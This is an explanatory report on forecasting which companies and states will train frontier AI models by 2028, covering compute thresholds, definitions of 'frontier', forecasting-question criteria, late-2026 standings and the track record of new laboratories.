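# Forecasting which AI developers will reach the frontier: capability, intent and demand

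## What these forecasts are about and who relies on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or close to the best that exists, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself, whether or not it releases them. Forecasting frontier developers means estimating the probability that each of a list of companies, laboratories and states will have a frontier model at some later date. Each forecaster has to decide, and write down, how close to the best a model must come.

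Forecasts usually look two, five or ten years ahead, and these horizons call for rather different work. Data centres take time to build and chips take time to arrive, so most of the developers at the frontier in December 2028 have probably begun to buy what they need, and forecasters can look for evidence of those purchases. Ten-year forecasts are harder because some future competitors may not exist yet. In December 2016, OpenAI was a year old, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all serious competitors today, did not exist.

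### Who needs the answer

Laws on frontier AI place duties on particular developers, and regulators have to prepare to oversee those developers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. If a regulator expects three developers to pass that threshold and eight do, it will have too few inspectors and no working contacts at the other five. If it prepares for a developer that never trains a model of that size, it wastes effort on writing guidance and hiring specialists.

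Security planners care about how far apart developers are as well as who they are. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government could slow down for longer than its lead allows if it overlooks a strong Chinese developer, or never slow down if it imagines rivals that don't exist. Qian thinks Americans are more prone to imagine rivals. She notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people have gone on describing China as about to catch up.

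Elsewhere, governments worry about depending on foreign AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to achieve AI sovereignty, meaning control of at least part of the chain from chips to models. Segal doubts that they can. If development continues to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI speeds up AI research, the followers may never catch up. A government that wrongly expects its national champion to reach the frontier spends public money and still ends up buying from foreign firms. Segal points out that those firms could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content moderation. But a government that gives up on a domestic developer with a real chance may lose it for lack of a fairly modest subsidy.

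Many investors now back "neolabs", the press's name for recent start-ups that have raised large sums to build advanced AI, usually with well-known researchers as founders. An investor can lose the whole stake in one that never trains a competitive model, but overlooking a developer that succeeds can also be expensive. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025.

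Safety researchers use these forecasts to decide which developers to approach. Insight into the strengths and weaknesses of new models is mostly confined to the companies that build them, so anyone who wants to test a model for dangerous behaviour or persuade a developer to adopt a safeguard has to build a relationship with the company early. For these researchers, overlooking a developer that reaches the frontier is much worse than spending some months on one that doesn't, because the overlooked developer could produce a very powerful model when no outside researcher knows whom to contact there.

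### Making a frontier model

Developers make a frontier model in stages. During pre-training, a program runs huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next fragment. The largest models have trillions of parameters. The Chinese developer Z.AI planned 3 trillion for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to a Reuters report that the Ukrainian site GSMinfo relayed in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

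The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks or longer pieces of office work, people or automatic checkers score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the performance of reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before an answer, comes from this stage. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can cost far less than matching the stronger model from scratch, but it only works if someone else has already built the stronger model and its outputs are accessible.

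A training run on 10,000 Nvidia H100s would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. The H100 is the data-centre chip that most people in the field use as a yardstick. It performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run might get 40 percent of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

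Forecasters measure the size of a job in FLOP. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, because developers own or rent a mixture of designs. The research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips, as described in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so two fleets of the same nominal size can train models at quite different speeds.

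The final training run accounts for only part of a developer's spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A forecaster who looks only at the FLOP used to train a finished model will therefore underestimate what a newcomer has to spend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

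Developers can buy chips more easily than they can hire the staff to use them. The work involves keeping tens of thousands of processors running on one training run for weeks, and guessing which small experiments will still work at a thousand times the scale. People mostly learn these skills on the job, at the few organisations that do this work. Segal reports that the United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier.

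### What a forecaster has to weigh

A developer's technical capability to build a frontier model consists of its compute, skilled people, data and know-how. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents of compute, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70 percent.

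Ownership of chips is a poor guide to who will train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. A great deal of hardware is held by companies that could attempt a frontier model but have so far used it for other things. These companies differ from the frontier laboratories in intent, meaning the decision to build frontier models and the willingness to keep paying for them. SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI developer under the name SpaceXAI, has expanded its data centres quickly and has also begun to rent some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. It could use the same chips to train its own models or rent them to competitors, and a forecaster cannot tell from the number of chips which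 use it will favour in 2028.

Demand is what customers, investors or governments will pay for a developer's models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that business users' weekly requests to its frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. This is decent evidence that businesses will use better models when they can get them, but weak evidence that they would buy from a newcomer, because it covers only OpenAI's own customers.

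Forecasters also have to deal with unobserved investment, meaning compute, money, staff or models that a developer has and outsiders cannot see. DeepSeek is the usual example, but it published models and technical papers throughout 2024, and much of the surprise came from people who had not been reading them. Google is a clearer example. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the compute that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is that wide mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

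Forecasting mistakes often come from relying on just one of these factors. Qian complains that commentators on China mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, which amounts to considering only intent or only technical capability.

### Where the scheme comes from

Military threat assessment separates what a rival can do from what it wants to do. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' adage "threat = capability × intent" to its apparent source, a 1958 paper by the American political scientist J. David Singer on threat perception and the arms race. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent".

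Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if either one is zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, reasoned that a state would stop feeling threatened if its adversary lost either its weapons or its hostile purpose, and he proposed transferring the weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat in fact disappeared when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent but left the capability. Similarly, a new chief executive or a bad year for the parent company can end an AI developer's effort to reach the frontier even though its data centres remain.

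The word "estimated" in Singer's formula matters as much as the multiplication, because the formula describes an observer's beliefs, and the observer may be wrong about both terms. The terms also depend on each other. A company with strong intent buys chips, and a company with idle chips tends to find a reason to use them, so a forecaster who multiplies two separately guessed probabilities will often get too low an estimate.

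Political scientists use a similar pair of concepts, "opportunity and willingness", which Harvey Starr and Benjamin Most developed in the 1970s and 1980s to study war. Opportunity covers whatever makes an action possible for a state, such as proximity and resources, and willingness covers the motives and calculations of its decision-makers. Starr and Most argued that an action requires both. Siverson and Starr (1990) tested this in *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war* by examining whether states at peace were more likely to enter a war when a neighbour or ally was already fighting. They found that the probability of war spreading rose substantially with opportunity and with willingness, particularly where geographic and political ties coincided. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation use much the same division.

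The older schemes have no term for customers. A state can keep missiles for decades without selling any, but a laboratory that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute needs someone to keep paying for it. Forecasts about AI developers therefore need demand as a separate factor. When a government funds a project, it is also the customer, so demand and intent are nearly the same.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

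As of 4 December 2026, the best public models come from American companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, lists the vendors' release dates: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Google models (Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, ranks Fable 5.2 first with 65 points. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort, and that the top models tie at 62 at the next setting down.

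The number of American developers on the list depends on the definition. Gul counts three champions. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Meta, OpenAI and Google ahead of every Chinese developer on the index. Epoch AI covers the compute of five American developers, and its figures for the end of 2025 are the latest that compare them all.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
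|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These numbers have certainly changed since. OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Amazon and Microsoft are missing from the table, although both train their own models. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* gives them as examples of cloud companies and says Epoch has no formal criteria for choosing which companies its database covers.

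China has other developers further behind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, scores 47. Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent also train large models, and the last three released new ones in November. Estimates of the gap differ, partly because they measure different things. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent on 9 October, the lowest on record. On the Artificial Analysis scores, the gap is 28 percent. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware repeats the figure without mentioning that it covers only cyber tasks. The gap also depends on whether models can use tools. According to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의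 세 가지 답안지*, from the Korean site OhmyNews, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 36.8 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, against 56.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With search and code execution, it scores 63.9 to Opus 5's 63.6. Anthropic says its newer Fable 5.2 scores 74.2 with tools.

The gap may widen in 2027. Since 19 November Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use advanced American chips in foreign data centres above 750 H100-equivalents, GSMinfo reports. The smallest fleet in the table is about 800 times that size. Z.AI may have to hold GLM-5.5 back until at least the first quarter of 2027, and Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months. Both companies also face tighter defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic.

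No other country is close to the United States and China on the available evidence, though that evidence is older. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, and estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. Mistral AI in France is the European developer usually named as a candidate for the frontier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its chips and budget come from California.

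The leading AI model changes often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for that long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count includes changes between models from the same developer. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. The number of releases explains some of this turnover. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have launched 44 models between them this year, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Forecasters therefore have little hope of naming the leader on a given day in 2028, but a much better chance of naming the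 developers that will be within a few months of it.

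## Defining "frontier" so that a forecast can be checked

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about Moonshot AI and still disagree about whether it will be a frontier developer in 2028, if one counts only the best model in the world as frontier and the other counts any model less than a year behind it. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The criteria have to specify a measure, a distance from the best model, a date, a source of data, and whether a model that no outsider has used can count.

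The shortest definition of a frontier developer is a list of names. In one question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, "Frontier AI Company" means OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This works for forecasting what those three companies will do, but not for forecasting which others will join them.

### Thresholds in compute

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that such proxies are often easier to administer than performance measures and more predictable for companies.

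Even a fixed compute threshold needs detailed rules for deciding whether it has been met. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the event is a training run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP for a model published by 31 May 2027. The organisers use the developer's own statement about its compute over any outside estimate. If the developer gives no figure, they wait for Epoch AI's estimate and accept it even if Epoch AI labels it speculative. If Epoch AI has stopped making estimates, they consult other experts. They will void the question if they learn that a model published before September 2025 had already passed the threshold. Models of every kind qualify, including a large enough biology model that is not general-purpose.

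A fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer test of whether a model is at the frontier as developers learn to do more with the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimates of this algorithmic progress range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At those rates, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with between 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the original threshold. Brundage and colleagues add that pre-training compute, which the early regulations measured, has become a poorer guide to capability because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more.

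A relative threshold moves with the leaders. Forecasters who drafted a list of AI questions in 2023 defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, had performed a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time, meaning at least one-hundredth its size. This is generous, because a hundredfold gap amounts to about three years of growth at the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, 4.6 times a year.

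Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the public's forecasts, hosted several questions about "Frontier AI labs" from 2023. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which copies one of them, lists four labs that qualified on 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would also have qualified with about ten times more training compute.

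A definition of this kind can include surprising developers. Metaculus resolved *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) as "yes" on 6 September 2023, probably because the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon 180B model that day. Few people would have called the institute a rival to OpenAI. The equivalent question about China, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved as "yes" on 28 May 2024, about eight months before DeepSeek alarmed the stock market. A forecaster trying to predict that alarm would have needed a stricter definition.

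### Ranks and lags

Forecasters can measure performance directly by a developer's place on a public ranking. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, counts a released model as frontier if it is "top-5 on a recognized index". It compares Reflection AI's first model, which scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, with a fifth-place score of 54. The top five entries on that index scored between 54 and 58 in October, so FutureSearch is evidently ranking models rather than companies, and one company with several strong models can take several of the five places.

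Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* sets a stricter standard. The new lab must take first place, share it, or hold second place alone, judged by the most accepted benchmarks and user opinion of the time. Traders soon raised cases that the author had not foreseen. One asked whether DeepSeek's R1 already qualified, since it led some tests and came second on another. The author wanted to see whether it did as well elsewhere before deciding. Others asked whether a company could qualify by fine-tuning another lab's open-weight model. They argued that if Meta released the parameters of the best model in the world, dozens of near-copies would share first place. The author had meant to accept fine-tuned models but then ruled them out. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing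 frontier model. Their definition suits auditors, who care about what a model can do, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know which companies can train a frontier model.

Ranks are precise only if the organisers specify details such as when to check them and how to break ties. Good Judgment Open, for example, asked which company would lead LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It said it would check the ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026 and break any tie by the higher Arena Score, then by the number of votes.

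The other way to use performance is to set a maximum lag. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", as measured by a wide range of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

A one-year lag can mean different gaps in performance at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. A developer 14 points behind is now one year behind, but at the earlier pace it would have been almost two years behind. Brundage and colleagues note that if scores stopped rising, very few systems would qualify as frontier, since the best model of a year ago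 would be as good as the best today. This may not last, because a long standstill would give weaker developers time to catch up.

### Models that nobody outside has used

A rule that counts only released models is much easier to apply, but it can miss the developers that matter most. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised about $8 billion and published no model, product or paper in more than two years. It might train an excellent model and not release it. FutureSearch's definition counts an unreleased model if reporting and independent experts have credibly established that it is frontier-class. FutureSearch cites Anthropic's unreleased Mythos as a model judged from leaks and expert assessment.

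Someone has to judge whether a claim about an unreleased model is credible. Two honest readers of the same leak may reach opposite conclusions, and a company has an interest in letting investors believe that its secret model is excellent. A question writer who wants to include unreleased models should name a small panel before the question opens and say what evidence it may use. Otherwise, the question can count only released models, which means it will record some developers as reaching the frontier months after they did. Both approaches are workable, but they should produce different probabilities, especially for a company like Safe Superintelligence.

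### How many models pass each threshold

The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. In 2025 Kumar and Manning estimated how many AI models each kind of threshold would cover. To do so, they calculated how much computing AI investment would pay for, estimated the share that would go to training rather than to serving users, and divided that share among training runs of different sizes.

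To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose the world's AI spending buys 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year and a fifth of it, 10²⁸, goes to training. If a tenth of that goes to runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the average run in this band uses 3 × 10²⁵, developers will train about 33 models of that size. The count depends heavily on how developers divide the training compute, since the same 10²⁷ FLOP could instead go to a single run.

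When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed 10²⁶. Their 90 percent range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Under a relative rule, which covers models within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The absolute counts rise because training runs keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed. When all runs grow at roughly the same rate, the number close to the largest stays about the same.

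Epoch AI instead started with the largest run. It estimated the run's size by multiplying the number of chips that the biggest cluster's budget can buy by the speed of the chips and the length of the run. With middle values from its inputs, $10 billion buys about 280,000 H100s at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. At 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, these perform about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI then projected how many notable models (such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time) developers would publish each year, and drew that many runs from the historical distribution of run sizes relative to the largest.

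| Epoch AI's scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario first had a $300 billion cluster. Epoch AI cut it after calculating that the runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

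The two projections roughly agree on large models. Epoch AI's median is about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030, which implies about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. They agree less about the models closest to the frontier. Epoch AI's median is 11 such models in 2030, after growth of 11 percent a year, which implies about seven in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from Epoch AI's restriction to notable models with known compute. The historical trend is also weak. Since 2010, the median year has had only three models that close to the largest training run.

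So far, we can check the forecasts' starting points better than the forecasts themselves. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for the later date ranging from 10 to 80. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote only that some recent models were thought to have crossed 10²⁶. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have launched 44 models this year, which makes 20 new models of that size believable but doesn't confirm the figure, because the 44 include smaller models and several versions built on a single pre-training run. The 10²⁷ FLOP threshold will provide a better test. Epoch AI's median forecast is that models will reach that level about a year after 10²⁶, which xAI's Grok 3 passed in February 2025.

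Counts of models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are probably too low, because models far behind the frontier often attract too little attention to enter a database of notable models. Epoch AI's median forecast puts the first 10²⁸ FLOP training run in 2028, when 10²⁵ will be a thousandth of the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and it classed 156 of them as notable. An earlier search had found 81, so some of the growth in such counts may reflect more searching.

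All of these are counts of models, not developers, so sixteen models near the largest run could come from five developers or from sixteen. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training, whereas a regulator might count two. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. The Metaculus question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) does count developers, and its forecasters expected about six.

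### Ten developers under four definitions

The choice of definition already changes which of today's companies count as frontier developers. The table applies four definitions to ten developers as of 4 December 2026. Each company takes only one place in the ranking column.

| Developer | Run above 10²⁵ FLOP | "Leading lab": run within a factor of 100 of the record | Top five companies, Artificial Analysis index | No more than a year behind the best |
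|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Borderline | Probably |
| Moonshot AI | Undisclosed | Probably | Borderline | Probably |
| Z.AI | Undisclosed | Probably | No | Probably |
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed | Probably | No | Probably |
| Thinking Machines | Undisclosed | Unknown | No | Probably not |
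| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Unknown | No | No |

The compute columns are reliable for the first five companies, even though they publish little. Even the smallest of their fleets, SpaceXAI's, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about half a day, and Epoch AI estimated the training compute of SpaceXAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the other companies, the forecaster has to guess. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, the "leading lab" bar for a new run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in two weeks. If the record has kept growing at 4.6 times a year, the bar is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same chips would need three months. A relative threshold therefore depends on two unpublished numbers, the candidate's compute and the leader's.

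In the ranking column, Moonshot and SpaceXAI are the most likely to place fifth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Moonshot's best model scores 47, so it would miss a top five of individual models, where the lowest score was already 54 in October. Chinese developers do better in the lag column. Z.AI's gap of six to seven months on cyber tasks is well under a year, and so is DeepSeek's on Humanity's Last Exam when models can use tools. Neither result covers general performance, which is why that column has "probably". Moonshot may also move in and out of the category if its major releases come a year or more apart.

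The two definitions also constrain the probabilities differently. A top five always has exactly five members, so the probabilities for all candidates, including unnamed ones, must add up to five, and a newcomer can enter only by displacing another company. A one-year lag doesn't fix the number of companies, so eight may qualify today and three or twelve in 2028. Giving Thinking Machines the same probability under both definitions is therefore a mistake.

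### Criteria that survive until 2028

Index scores can change even when the models don't. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released, and FutureSearch puts it at about 25 on the current, rebased scale. If a forecasting question had required "a score of at least 50", the rebasing would have made that threshold much harder to reach. LMArena caused a smaller problem when it redesigned its site in May 2025, and Good Judgment Open had to announce which of the leaderboards would count.

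A question can also become unusable if it depends on a finding that an institution stops pursuing. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was about whether the government would find that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, when the forecasters' estimate stood at 90 percent, so they got no score even if they were right about the models. President Trump had that day revoked the executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which may explain the annulment.

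For a forecast about December 2028, a one-year lag with a named reference model avoids most of these problems. A developer could count as frontier if it trained its own general-purpose model and that model, on 31 December 2028, scores at least as high as the best model released by 31 December 2027. Both scores would have to come from the same edition of the Artificial Analysis index, so that rescaling affects them equally. If Artificial Analysis no longer tests the older model, the organisers would use Epoch AI's index, and if that is also unavailable, the panel that judges unreleased models would decide. Fine-tuned versions of other companies' models would not count. Two people who disagree about whether Moonshot is at the frontier could both use this criterion, though it is wordy and would exclude a developer with a brilliant but narrow model.

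## Listing the candidates and finding how often newcomers succeed

After settling on a definition, a forecaster needs to list the developers that might meet it. The list should include the current leaders, large firms that own a lot of compute but have no leading model, new laboratories, Chinese developers, and government-funded projects. These groups appear in different kinds of records, so no single source covers them all.

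### Where to look

Public rankings are one place to find the leaders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives LMArena's user ratings for March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, closely followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, while Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek 79. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters prefer its answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time.

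Large firms without a leading model are easier to find in hardware records. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle appear in Epoch AI's data on chip owners but not in its data on the leading developers' compute, which makes them candidates based on technical capability alone. Data on buildings can also add names, such as Huawei, which runs an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that centre's computing capacity at only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

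Investors keep lists of new laboratories, and their counts differ enormously.

| Who counted | New laboratories | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe, an Israeli fund | 10 | $11.6 billion |
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion |

Ámbito's *Neolabs* relays the shortest count, which adds up only each company's latest large funding round. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports the Economist's count, which covers companies founded over two years. The count by the venture firm Leonis Capital, whose report the Chinese site Sina republished in September 2026, includes laboratories working on humanoid robots, drug discovery and world models (systems that predict how an environment will change). Most of these laboratories will never compete with OpenAI. In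 Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*, about $15 billion of the $40 billion counted went to laboratories pursuing general intelligence.

A list of candidates goes out of date within months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, so a list made in July could not have included it. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has closed its first funding round with a staff of 43. To predict the next laboratories, Leonis Capital suggests asking which researchers are about to leave the leading developers and how much their shares there are worth. Google DeepMind deserves particular attention, since Radical Ventures traces more than 40 founders to it, more than to the other three leading laboratories combined.

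For Chinese developers and state projects, databases of models are more useful than databases of funding. Using a looser definition of "frontier" than the one used here, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's data for 2025, 79 of them from Chinese organisations. Epoch AI's data also include Falcon 180B, the model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute that probably settled one of the Metaculus questions. Epoch AI scores it at 111.7 on its Capabilities Index, level with Mistral 7B, a far smaller model from the same month, and about nine points below Anthropic's Claude Instant of August 2023.

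A list drawn from press coverage misses some candidates because journalists mostly hear about a young company when it raises money or hires someone famous. DeepSeek's parent, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for its early models, so there were no funding rounds to write about. Rankings in the business press also exclude whole groups. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026) covers only private companies, which rules out Google and Meta, and weighs revenue, valuation and market share. The press also gives Safe Superintelligence far more attention than its published work would justify. Even a careful list should end with a line for developers that nobody has named yet, especially in a ten-year forecast.

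### Eighteen start-ups and four relaunches

The table below covers start-ups founded since 2019 that set out to train leading general-purpose models, followed by four laboratories that large companies created or reorganised. A model is "near the best" if it was at least as good as the best model released a year earlier. The money column counts only investment up to two years after founding, because later investment is often a reward for success. "Borderline" marks a model whose standing depends mainly on the company's own tests or on a single ranking.

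| Developer | Founded or relaunched | Raised in first two years | First model near the best | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Under $0.2bn | Command R+, April 2024 (borderline) | Sells models to businesses |
| Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Under $0.2bn | GLM-4, January 2024 (borderline) | Probably within a year of the best |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Under $0.2bn | None | Gave up competing on general models in 2024 |
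| Anthropic | Early 2021 | About $1bn | Claude, March 2023 | First on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Character.AI | November 2021 | About $0.2bn | None | Founders went to Google in 2024 |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Under $1bn | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | Still trains general models |
| Adept | Early 2022 | About $0.4bn | None | Founders went to Amazon in 2024 |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | $1.5bn | Inflection-2, November 2023 (borderline) | Most staff went to Microsoft in 2024 |
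| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | March 2023 | About $12bn | Grok-2, August 2024 | Probably within a year of the best |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Over $1bn | Kimi K1.5, January 2025 (borderline) | Best Chinese model on the index |
| 01.AI | Spring 2023 | Under $1bn | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 (borderline) | Stopped training very large models in 2025 |
| Baichuan | April 2023 | Under $1bn | None | Turned to medical AI |
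| Mistral AI | April 2023 | About $1.2bn | Mistral Large, February 2024 | About $400 million in annual revenue |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Under $1bn | Step-2, November 2024 (borderline) | Still trains general models |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | No outside money | V3, December 2024 | Probably within a year of the best |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | About $2bn | None | First model far behind |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Over $1bn | None | No published model |
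| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2bn | None so far | First model far behind |
| Google DeepMind | April 2023 | Parent's money | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Top three |
| Amazon's AGI team | 2023 | Parent's money | Nova Pro, December 2024 (borderline) | Outside the top five |
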